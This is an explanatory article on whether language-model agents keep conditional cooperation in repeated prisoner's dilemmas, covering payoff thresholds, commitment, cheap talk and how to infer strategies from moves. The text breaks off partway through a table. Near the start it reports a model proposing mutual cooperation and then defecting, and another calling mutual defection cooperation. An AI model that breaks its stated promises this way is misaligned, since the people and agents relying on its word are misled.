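# Whether language-model agents sustain conditional cooperation in repeated games

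## Repeated dilemmas and conditional strategies

Conditional cooperation means cooperating with a partner who cooperates and stopping when the partner does not. Economists and biologists have long studied it with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and since about 2023 researchers have had large language models play the same game. Large language models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on very large amounts of text and write replies to prompts. The model acts as an agent in these experiments, and software extracts a move from each of its replies and awards points based on both players' moves.

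Agents that can also send messages often write something like "I will cooperate if you do", but they don't always follow through. *From Apology to Action* (2026) gives several examples from games between models. In one, Gemini said it would cooperate in the next round, and both agents then did. In another, Claude proposed that both sides cooperate, then defected while its opponent cooperated. In a third, Claude described mutual defection as cooperation. Judging whether a model will keep its promise therefore requires looking at its moves. But most moves are uninformative, because as long as both sides cooperate, a player who would punish a defection behaves identically to one who would tolerate it.

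### A single round

The game takes its name from a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker. Police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can confess or stay silent. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both confess than if both stay silent. Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the other suspect, not the police) and confessing counts as defecting. Experiments replace the prison terms with points, very often these, with the player's own points first:

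| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers have standard letters: T = 5 for the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R = 3 for the reward of mutual cooperation, P = 1 for the punishment of mutual defection, and S = 0 for the "sucker's payoff" of cooperating with a defector. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. Most work on the repeated game also requires 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), so that players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

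If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is better in both cases, so game theorists call it the dominant strategy. A player can work this out from its own payoffs without predicting the partner's choice. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

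### Repetition and the last round

When the same two players meet repeatedly, a move in one round can change what the partner does in the next. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection against it and then always defects. Defecting on this partner earns 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2, but each later round then earns at most 1 point instead of 3, a loss of at least 2. Defection therefore has no net benefit if one more round follows, and it lowers the total score if two or more do.

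Cooperation is harder to justify if both players know which round is the last. In round ten of ten, no later rounds remain, so defection dominates as it does in a single-round game. Both players can foresee this, so cooperating in round nine cannot secure cooperation in round ten, and defection dominates in round nine too. The same argument, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to round one.

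People do not generally play this way, and the evidence dates from the game's beginnings. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the two did not settle on constant defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) reports that John Nash, in comments he sent to Flood and Dresher, thought it unrealistic to expect anyone to reason back through a hundred moves. He distinguished such a game from one of indefinite length, in which every round has a fixed chance of being the last, and noted that permanent punishment of a first defection can be an equilibrium strategy in the indefinite game.

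The continuation probability, δ, is the chance that another round follows the current one. The average number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so δ = 0.9 gives ten rounds and δ = 0.25 gives about 1.33. No round is certain to be the last, so backward induction has no known final round to start from.

Experimenters differ in what they tell a model about the length of the game. The prompts in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) gave the total number of rounds, ten, and the current round number. Chaipat, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, ran thirty rounds but told the model only that the game had a good chance of continuing. Two models that both defect in round ten may therefore be responding to different situations, since only the first study's prompts identified that round as the last.

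### Strategies as lists of probabilities

A strategy specifies a move for every history of play, including histories that never occur. Many well-known strategies depend only on the previous round, and five probabilities of cooperating describe each one. The first, p₀, applies to round one. The other four apply after each possible outcome of the previous round. These outcomes are written CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first, so CD means that the player cooperated and the partner defected.

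| Strategy | Rule | (p₀; CC, CD, DC, DD) |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate whatever happens | (1; 1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Always defect | Defect whatever happens | (0; 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move | (1; 1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Generous tit-for-tat | As tit-for-tat, but forgive a defection with small probability q | (1; 1, q, 1, q) |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the partner defects once, then defect for good | (1; 1, 0, 0, 0) |
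| Win-stay lose-shift | Repeat the last move if it earned 5 or 3, otherwise switch | (1; 1, 0, 0, 1) |

Grim trigger can be played using only the previous round's outcome, because the player's own last move shows whether punishment has begun. Once the player has defected, the previous outcome is always DC or DD, and both lead to another defection. This works only while moves go through as intended. If the player cooperated by accident during the punishment and the partner cooperated too, the outcome would be CC and the five-number version would return to cooperation, which the rule as stated in words forbids.

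Some rules do not fit the format. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, so it has to look back two rounds. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* that a memory of two rounds means sixteen possible histories, and so sixteen probabilities for the later rounds alone. Gradual answers each defection with as many defections as the partner has made so far, so no fixed number of past rounds is enough to apply it. It is one of the ten programmed strategies that Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) set against models in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*.

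### Six rounds with one defection

Suppose the partner plays C, C, D, C, C, C regardless of what it meets. Each strategy responds as follows.

| Strategy | Moves in rounds 1–6 | Own points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C C C C C C | 15 | 20 |
| Always defect | D D D D D D | 26 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | C C C D C C | 17 | 17 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | C C C D C C, or C C C C C C if it forgives | 17 or 15 | 17 or 20 |
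| Grim trigger | C C C D D D | 21 | 11 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C C C D D D | 21 | 11 |

Five of the six strategies are indistinguishable through round three. The partner's defection in that round separates most of them, but grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift still match. Grim trigger keeps defecting to punish the partner, while win-stay lose-shift keeps defecting because that earns 5 points. Only another defection by the partner, say in round seven, would tell them apart. Both players would then earn 1 point, and in round eight win-stay lose-shift would switch back to cooperation while grim trigger continued to defect. Generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.1, the value that Payne and Alloui-Cros used, would look exactly like tit-for-tat nine times out of ten.

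A strategy called Forgiver, (1; 1, 0, 1, 1), also behaves like tit-for-tat here. It defects only after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected. The two strategies would differ after mutual defection, when Forgiver cooperates and tit-for-tat defects.

The points in the table say little about which strategy is better. Always defect comes out on top because this partner never hits back.

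### Tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports the first, in which fourteen programs, submitted mostly by game theorists, all played one another. Tit-for-tat, Anatol Rapoport's entry, won. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the second, which had a larger field. Tit-for-tat won again, although the entrants had seen the first result and could prepare for it. This time they did not know how long the games would be. They were told that each game had a 0.00346 chance of ending after each move, which made the median length 200 moves.

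Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code of all 63 programs running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate related program won 31%. Tit-for-tat's original win was therefore fairly likely, but it depended on a cooperative field in which the average program cooperated 75% of the time. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random, tit-for-tat lost its lead.

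If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection, the first copies it back, and they keep taking turns defecting, each averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Two win-stay, lose-shift players recover quickly. The one who slipped earns 5 and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund argued for this rule, which they also called Pavlov, in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993).

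### How a language model plays

Entrants in Axelrod's tournaments submitted programs and could not intervene once play began. With a language model, the software usually sends a new prompt each round containing the rules, the payoffs and some record of earlier moves, and the model replies with one move. The model keeps no memory between rounds, so its only record of the game is what the prompt contains. Payne and Alloui-Cros supplied up to twenty past moves and the stopping probability, and asked for some reasoning followed by a single letter for the move. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked for only the letter.

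The number of past rounds shown to a model can change how it carries out a conditional strategy. Chaipat and colleagues showed their model only the last ten rounds. Suppose a model with that limit follows the rule "defect for good once the partner has defected". If the partner defects and then cooperates for ten rounds, the defection is no longer in the prompt, and a model following the rule would cooperate again. Similarly, a model can see in round five a promise it wrote in round one only if the software copies that promise into the prompt.

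### Stated, enacted and committed

This section distinguishes three concepts that people often conflate. A *stated rule* is a conditional strategy that an agent puts into words. An *enacted strategy* is the rule that best describes the agent's moves. A *committed strategy* is one that the player cannot abandon once play begins, or can abandon only by accepting a penalty.

The rules that agents state tend to be vague about what they will do after a defection, which is what distinguishes many conditional strategies. *The Memory Curse* (2026) quotes the reasoning of Llama-4-Scout, a Meta model, in a related game, the traveler's dilemma. Shown eighty past rounds, the model considered "tit for tat" or "maintaining cooperation unless the other player defects". The second phrase leaves out the response to defection, so it fits tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift equally well. "I will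 cooperate if you do" also leaves it out.

Enacted strategies have a different weakness, since several rules can produce the same moves. A player that starts by cooperating and then repeats its own last move looks like a reciprocator until its partner defects. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found a similar tendency in its agents, whose choices depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's. Comparing words with moves requires an experiment that records both. In one such experiment, *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played indefinitely repeated games, with messages beforehand, against GPT-5.2 or another person.

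Commitment means that a player cannot abandon its rule, which neither words nor a good record can guarantee. Axelrod's programs were committed in this sense. A model's message is cheap talk, the game theorists' term for a message that doesn't directly affect payoffs or bind anyone. Even a committed strategy can differ from its description, though. Knight and colleagues found a bug in the code of Champion, the runner-up in Axelrod's second tournament, that could carry the count of one opponent's cooperative moves over into the next match. The program would then have consistently followed a rule that its author had not intended.

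### What "sustained" requires

To sustain conditional cooperation, a model has to open by cooperating, continue while its partner cooperates, retaliate if the partner defects, and then follow its rule. Tit-for-tat requires it to resume cooperating as soon as the partner has, while grim trigger requires it never to cooperate again. A model breaks its stated rule if it forgives under grim trigger or never forgives under tit-for-tat. A high cooperation rate is not enough to show conditional cooperation, because a model that cooperates unconditionally has the highest possible rate.

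An agent also has to sustain conditional cooperation with different partners, over different game lengths and under different wordings of the same game. Early cooperation with one partner is weak evidence that it will. In a game that Chaipat and colleagues show in full, a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, cooperated for seven rounds with a partner that always cooperated, then defected for the remaining twenty-three. Defecting was profitable, but a conditional cooperator would have kept cooperating with this partner.

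Wording can matter just as much. Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated on its first move in all fifty trials when Pal and colleagues used a neutral prompt, but in none of fifty after they added the sentence "Think about winning." *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that cooperation also differs between providers and model generations. A result therefore applies primarily to the model version that produced it.

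## When reciprocity sustains itself and what commitment adds

A player may keep a conditional promise because doing so is in its interest, or because it cannot break the promise. Game theory gives exact conditions for the first case, and they depend heavily on δ, the chance of another round. They are often easier to meet for cooperating than for punishing, and much of the value of commitment is in ensuring punishment when only cooperating is in the player's interest.

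### The grim-trigger threshold

Suppose both players use grim trigger. A round that lies k rounds ahead takes place with probability δᵏ, so a player who earns R every round expects R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ) points. A player who defects now earns T once. The partner then defects for good, and the best reply is to defect as well, which adds δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

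With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4 = 1/2, which corresponds to an average game of two rounds. In *Playing Against the Machine*, people played GPT-5.2 for payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, and δ was 0.8, well above the threshold of 0.35 for sustaining cooperation.

The sucker's payoff S is missing from the formula because nobody receives it while both players follow the strategy. It matters a good deal to a player who is unsure about the partner. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) condenses the repeated game into a single choice between cooperating under grim trigger and defecting. With δ = 0.8 and payoffs of 5, 3, 1, 0, the player's average points per round are:

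| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays grim trigger** | 3 | 0.8 |
| **Player always defects** | 1.8 | 1 |

Two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium, and so are two constant defectors. Grim trigger is the better choice if the partner is at least one-seventh likely to play it too. At δ = 0.6 that probability must be at least one half, and at δ = 0.5 the player must be certain that the partner will play grim trigger. Cooperation therefore becomes possible once δ passes the threshold, and raising δ further lowers the risk of trying it.

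Many other outcomes are also equilibria. According to the folk theorem, players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs in which both earn more than P, provided δ is high enough. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, concludes that saying that a behaviour occurs in an equilibrium of such a game means little, since almost any behaviour does.

### Tit-for-tat needs more patience

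Tit-for-tat punishes more lightly than grim trigger, which opens up another way to exploit it. Permanent defection earns the same against either strategy, so that temptation again disappears at δ = 1/2. But against tit-for-tat a player can also defect once, cooperate in the next round while the partner retaliates, and return to mutual cooperation. Over those two rounds the player expects T + δS instead of R + δR. Resisting is at least as good when

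δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S),

which is 2/3 at 5, 3, 1, 0. A player who alternates defection and cooperation throughout the game simply repeats this two-round cycle, so the condition is the same. With δ = 0.6, alternating against tit-for-tat earns about 7.8 points on average and steady cooperation earns 7.5. Grim trigger would still deter the alternator at that δ.

This difference is easy to miss because both conditions give the same value for some common payoffs. For example, both give 1/2 for the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 used in the course notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

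### Threats that cost the punisher

A Nash equilibrium only requires that nobody gains by departing from the moves that players actually make. While two tit-for-tat players cooperate, neither has to retaliate, so their strategies can form a Nash equilibrium even if retaliating would not be worthwhile. Subgame perfection, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, rules this out. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes it as a test of credibility in which the strategies must form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including off-path histories, which never occur while everyone cooperates. To check this, it is enough to test whether a player could gain after any history by departing from the strategy for one move and then returning to it.

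Tit-for-tat depends only on the last round, so there are four cases, one for each combination of the two players' last moves. The table lists the player's own last move first and gives the player's expected points from the current round onward, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Last round | Tit-for-tat requires | If the player complies | If the player departs once | Complying is at least as good when |
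|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | Cooperate | 3/(1 − δ) | 5/(1 − δ²) | δ ≥ 2/3 |
| CD | Defect | 5/(1 − δ²) | 3/(1 − δ) | δ ≤ 2/3 |
| DC | Cooperate | 5δ/(1 − δ²) | 1/(1 − δ) | δ ≥ 1/4 |
| DD | Defect | 1/(1 − δ) | 5δ/(1 − δ²) | δ ≤ 1/4 |

No value of δ satisfies all four conditions, so tit-for-tat is never subgame perfect at these payoffs. It can be subgame perfect only if T − R equals P − S, and then only at a single value of δ. That value is 1/2 when T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

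The CD row matters for promises because it is where the partner has just defected and tit-for-tat calls for retaliation. If both players then stick to tit-for-tat, they take turns defecting. With δ = 0.9, the punisher expects 26.3 points from alternating defections but 30 from overlooking the lapse and returning to mutual cooperation. As Rasmusen puts it, the punisher would rather ignore the first defection.

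A player can sincerely promise to copy its partner's last move and still have good reason not to. Returning cooperation is worthwhile if δ is at least 2/3, but returning defection is worthwhile only if δ is at most 2/3. A partner who works this out can defect occasionally and expect forgiveness. Human participants in *Playing Against the Machine* carried out only about half of their threats to punish.

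Other threats are credible. Grim trigger passes the test at δ ≥ 1/2 if a defection by either player sets off the punishment. After a defection, each player expects the other to defect, so defecting is the best reply. But *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that a player who reacts only to the *partner's* defections fails the test. After defecting by accident, such a player would cooperate in the next round even though the partner is sure to defect, and would earn 0 instead of 1.

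Temporary punishment can also sustain cooperation. If both players defect for two rounds after any defection and then return to cooperating, the strategy is subgame perfect at δ ≥ 0.62. With three rounds of punishment, the threshold falls to δ ≥ 0.54. Because both players defect during the punishment, neither can gain by stopping early alone. Under tit-for-tat, by contrast, the offender is supposed to cooperate while the other player retaliates, which tempts the punisher to skip the retaliation.

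Even mutual punishment may not deter defection if the players expect to agree to forget it. Both would gain from such an agreement, earning 3 a round instead of 1. Game theorists call this kind of agreement renegotiation. *Playing Against the Machine* notes that its payoffs also allow cooperative equilibria that hold even when players can renegotiate.

### Partners and rivals

A partner strategy cooperates fully with a copy of itself and is a Nash equilibrium. *Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) uses a slightly stricter definition, in which a partner never defects first and, whenever it averages less than the mutual-cooperation payoff R, so does the other player. Anyone who meets such a strategy therefore does best by cooperating throughout. The paper also shows that, among strategies with one round of memory, a partner exists only if grim trigger is one, so a gentler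 one-round rule can't sustain cooperation where grim trigger fails.

For the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, the limits are as follows.

| Strategy | Most tempting way to exploit it | Deters exploitation when |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Defect for good | δ ≥ 0.50 |
| Two rounds of mutual defection, then a fresh start | Defect throughout | δ ≥ 0.62 |
| Tit-for-tat | Defect, make amends, defect again | δ ≥ 0.67 |
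| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving 10% of defections | Defect, make amends, defect again | δ ≥ 0.74 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Defect throughout | Never, if δ < 1 |
| Always cooperate | Defect throughout | Never |

Win-stay lose-shift does badly here because it returns to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. A constant defector alternates between earning 5 and 1 against it, which averages 3. But the 5 always comes first and the game may end before the 1, so the defector earns more in expectation than a cooperator at every δ below 1. The strategy does better when R is further above P.

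A rival strategy never earns less than its opponent, whatever strategy the opponent uses. It can never be the first to cooperate, because a constant defector would then gain a 5-point lead that the rival could not make up. A partner strategy must open with cooperation, so no strategy can be both a partner and a rival if the game has a finite expected length. Tit-for-tat, for example, is a partner at high δ but loses narrowly to a constant defector. If future rounds count as much as present ones, a strategy can be both, and *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* identifies strategies with three rounds of memory that are.

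Some rivals don't always defect. An extortionate strategy cooperates just often enough that the other player does best by always cooperating, but it keeps the larger share of the gains. In one experiment that Hilbe and colleagues describe, extortionate programs outscored their human opponents in every game, but generous programs earned more in total because people cooperated more with them. Whether a player appears to reciprocate well can thus depend on whether its goal is to earn a high score or to outscore its partner. The prompt "Think about winning", which stopped Claude Sonnet 4 from opening with cooperation, is arguably an instruction to outscore the partner.

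### Mistakes and generosity

The thresholds above assume that players always make the moves they intend. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) point out in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* that occasional mistakes of this kind cause cooperation between them to break down.

Suppose each move flips with a small probability ε. Once the players are taking turns defecting, a mistake by the one about to defect restores mutual cooperation, while an equally likely mistake by the one about to cooperate leads to mutual defection. A further mistake takes the pair from mutual defection back to taking turns. In the long run, the players spend a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, half taking turns and a quarter in mutual defection, so each cooperates 50% of the time and averages 2.25 points per round.

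Making mistakes rarer delays the decline but doesn't change the 50%. The delay helps in short games. With ε = 1%, two players get through ten rounds without a mistake 82% of the time. One-sided mistakes are worse, because if players sometimes defect by accident but never cooperate by accident, two tit-for-tat players end up defecting permanently.

Generous tit-for-tat repairs most of the damage. With ε = 1%, forgiving one defection in ten raises long-run cooperation from 50% to about 92%, and forgiving one in four raises it to about 96%. The cost is that forgiveness invites exploitation. A player who defects once against a partner that forgives with probability q, and then cooperates, gains nothing only if

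q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)),

or 1 − 2/(3δ) at 5, 3, 1, 0. That allows forgiveness of up to 26% of defections at δ = 0.9 and 17% at δ = 0.8. At δ = 2/3 it allows none at all.

A player with a longer memory can adjust its forgiveness in smaller steps. Glynatsi and colleagues study this in the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. In a game without discounting, a strategy that counts the other player's defections over the last n rounds is a partner strategy only if the upper limit on its chance of cooperating falls by c/(nb) for each defection it remembers. If b is three times c and the memory is two rounds, it may cooperate up to five times in six after one defection, and up to two times in three after two.

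### A known last round

When both players know which round is last, backward induction rules out cooperation in every round. Rasmusen shows that constant defection is the only Nash equilibrium outcome of the finite game, so even empty threats can't sustain cooperation. Backward induction also applies when players don't know which round is last but know the game will end before a fixed round, such as round 100.

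Constant defection is still not a dominant strategy in the repeated game, because the best plan depends on the partner. Against grim trigger in a hundred-round game, a player who defects from the start earns 104 points, while one who cooperates for 99 rounds and then defects earns 302. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) notes that even if one of two tit-for-tat players defects in the last round, the other has already collected 297 points, nearly three times what constant defection would have earned. The paper also cites a meta-analysis by Embrey and colleagues showing that people cooperate more at the start of longer games and less as a game goes on.

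David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) that cooperation can be rational in this game if a player thinks there is a small chance that their partner is committed to tit-for-tat.

Even a small chance that the partner is committed can make cooperation worthwhile. As a rough example, if a player thinks this chance is 5% and fears that an uncommitted partner would defect from the start, then with fifty rounds left, cooperating until the first defection yields an expected 0.05 × 150 + 0.95 × 49 = 54.05 points. Constant defection yields at most 54. The uncommitted partner also has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because its first unprovoked defection would reveal that it is uncommitted, and both players would defect from then on. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection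 stays below a limit that does not depend on the length of the game. So in a long enough game, players cooperate most of the time and defect near the end.

Nobody in this argument needs to be committed. It is enough that one player might be.

### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a player can gain by giving up options. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so an enemy who sees the fire may decide not to attack.

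A commitment with a large enough penalty gives a conditional cooperator a reason to carry out its threat to retaliate and keep its promise to cooperate. At δ = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player loses 3.7 points by retaliating against one lapse, so a 4-point penalty for forgiving gives it a reason to retaliate. In a known last round, defecting on a cooperator gains 2 points, so a penalty of slightly more than 2 points is enough to prevent defection.

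The content of a commitment matters as much as its firmness. If a player commits to cooperating unconditionally, its partner can earn 3 points by cooperating or 5 by defecting, so the partner defects. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that no such commitment leads to mutual cooperation in the one-round prisoner's dilemma. The player has to commit to a conditional rule, and the partner has to know the rule before choosing its own strategy. Rasmusen shows how much this timing matters in the finite game. If both players commit to strategies simultaneously, each still picks constant defection. If one commits first and the other sees it, one possible outcome is that the first player chooses grim trigger and the second cooperates until the last round, then defects. Over ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first player earns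 27 points and the second earns 32, compared with 10 each from constant defection.

Reputation can sometimes replace a commitment device. Rasmusen describes a chain store that would like to scare competitors out of twenty towns by starting a price war with the first one to enter. Backward induction implies that the store will never fight, because it has nothing to gain from fighting in the last town. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989) reaches a different result for one patient player facing a series of short-lived opponents. If the opponents think there is even a small chance that the player is committed to some action, such as always fighting, the player can act as a committed player would. Each time an opponent wrongly expects the player not to follow through, later opponents become more cautious. A sufficiently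 patient player therefore earns almost as much as if it were committed.

That result is of limited help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a short-lived partner plays once and does best by defecting, whatever the patient player's reputation. A reputation for always cooperating would only attract defectors. Reputation supports cooperation here if the patient player is known for following a conditional rule and the partner, or someone the partner cares about, will be there to face the response.

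### Programs that read each other

Computer programs allow a kind of commitment that does not need repetition. Moshe Tennenholtz proposed it in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program that takes the other program's code as input and outputs a move. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could earn more by submitting a different one.

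Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both earn 3. A player who submits anything else against it faces defection and earns at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a single round. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

Matching text is a fragile condition, since one extra space would make two cooperating programs defect. The program DupocBot avoids this by searching for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defecting if it finds none within a set length. Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the permitted proof length is large enough, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's.

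Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet developed conditional commitment more generally in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). They start from the problem that if both players say "I will cooperate if you do", they could keep their word either by both cooperating or by both defecting. In their model, a player can commit to a device whose action depends on which device the other player chose, so every pair of devices produces a definite result. Players can also decline to commit and play the original game. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund observe that conditional commitments give one-round games results like those of the folk theorem.

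Zhu and colleagues point out that commitment devices referring to other devices can nest without end, and that players have to disclose them. In their simpler version, each agent proposes a move, sees the other's proposal and decides whether to accept. The proposals bind the agents only if both accept; otherwise each moves freely. They prove that this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. Experimenters have since given programs, mediators and contracts of these kinds to language models.

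*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists threats, extortion, rigidity and mistaken commitments among the dangers that commitment also brings. For example, a player committed to grim trigger must punish an accidental defection forever, and an extortionist can use commitment as effectively as a cooperative player can.

### Why a message is different

Cheap talk can work only by changing what the players expect. With δ = 0.8, the repeated game has a cooperative equilibrium that yields 3 per round and an uncooperative one that yields 1, and a message may help the players settle on the better one.

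Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin set out two tests for when to believe such a message in *Cheap Talk* (1996). A message is *self-committing* if a speaker who expects the listener to believe it wants to carry it out. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In a single round, "I will cooperate" fails both tests. The speaker does better by defecting even if the listener believes the message, and wants the listener to believe it whether or not it is true.

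Repetition can make a promise of conditional cooperation worth keeping. At δ = 0.8, "I will play grim trigger" is self-committing: if the partner believes it and responds with grim trigger, keeping the promise earns 3 a round, while defecting earns an average of 1.8. But a player who plans to defect throughout also wants the partner to believe the message, because that raises its own average from 1 to 1.8. Robert Aumann raised this objection in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). A player may want to be believed whatever it plans to do, so the message reveals nothing about the plan.

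Farrell and Rabin were less pessimistic than Aumann and thought messages like this would often help in practice. Aumann's objection still limits what a listener can infer from words alone. It does not apply to a committed strategy that the partner can inspect, because an agent that intends to defect cannot display a cooperative one and defect anyway.

### Telling bound and unbound players apart

The theory predicts different moves from a player that is free to maximize its own points and one that has to follow tit-for-tat. At 5, 3, 1, 0:

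| Situation | Unbound player | Player bound to tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| δ falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | Stops cooperating | Plays as before |
| Known last round, after mutual cooperation | Defects | Cooperates |
| One lapse by a partner who otherwise plays tit-for-tat, δ = 0.9 | Forgives | Retaliates |

Experimenters should vary the continuation probability δ only after the player has committed to a rule, since a player could sensibly choose a different rule for a shorter game. A player may also fail to respond to δ without being committed. *Playing Against the Machine* reports earlier research in which GPT-3.5 agents cooperated at high rates whatever the value of δ, and GPT-4 also failed to respond to it. Nothing bound those older models to a rule, so they may have been following a habit or may not have worked out what δ implied.

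Last-round play is similarly ambiguous. A player with no binding commitment may still cooperate to the end if it cares about fairness or about keeping its word. The prediction that a player will defect in the last round applies only if the player cares solely about its points and the prompt makes clear which round is last.

Punishment helps distinguish bound players from unbound ones only when it lowers the punisher's own payoff, and in many situations it doesn't. Against a constant defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0, so both kinds of player will retaliate. In a known last round, defection is the best move anyway. A grim-trigger player whose partner has gone back to cooperating unconditionally earns 5 a round by continuing to defect. The informative case is a single defection by a partner who would return to cooperation if the player let it pass, with enough rounds likely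 to remain that letting it pass would earn the player more than retaliating.

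## Working out a strategy from observed moves

Different strategies can produce the same cooperation rate, the share of moves in which a player cooperates. Against a partner who cooperates at random half the time, tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and tossing a coin all lead a player to cooperate in about half the rounds. The rate also depends on the partner, since a tit-for-tat player cooperates in every round with a partner who always cooperates but only in the first round with one who always defects.

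An average cooperation rate also doesn't show how cooperative moves are spread across games. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 41.5% of its moves and Qwen3 235B in 43.5%. But Qwen either always or never cooperated in 60% of its games, compared with 9% for Claude.

### Rates after cooperation and after defection

A better measure compares how often a player cooperates right after its partner cooperated with how often it does so right after its partner defected. Tit-for-tat cooperates 100% of the time in the first case and 0% in the second, while an unconditional player cooperates at the same rate in both. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports these rates for 25 models. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection, while GPT-5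 Nano's rates were 2.1% and 1.0%. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%).

A large gap between how often an agent cooperates after its partner cooperates and how often it does so after its partner defects suggests conditional play but doesn't identify the rule. The paper likens Claude Opus 4.6 to tit-for-tat. It likens Gemini 3 Flash, which cooperated 83.6% of the time after cooperation and 0.3% after defection, to grim trigger because Gemini almost never forgave a defection. But the two strategies differ only once a partner that defected has gone back to cooperating, and the two rates don't separate those rounds from other rounds that follow cooperation.

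A model can cooperate more often after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects even when neither player is responding to the other. Suppose two copies of a model play each other many times. In half the games both cooperate throughout, perhaps because of how the prompt is worded, and in the other half both defect throughout. When the games are pooled, the model cooperates 100% of the time after its partner cooperates and 0% of the time after its partner defects, the same rates as tit-for-tat. Using a partner that moves at random avoids this problem, because the same model would then cooperate 50% of the time after either move.

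### Reciprocity, persistence and matching

A player may also be influenced by its own last move. The payoff-scaling paper, first posted in January 2026, separates this from the partner's influence. It starts from the four probabilities of cooperating after each outcome of the previous round. Write p(CD) for the probability after a round in which the player cooperated and the partner defected, and likewise for the other outcomes. The paper splits the four numbers into a base level and three differences:

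| Quantity | Formula | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger | Repeat own last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base level | ¼[p(CC) + p(CD) + p(DC) + p(DD)] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
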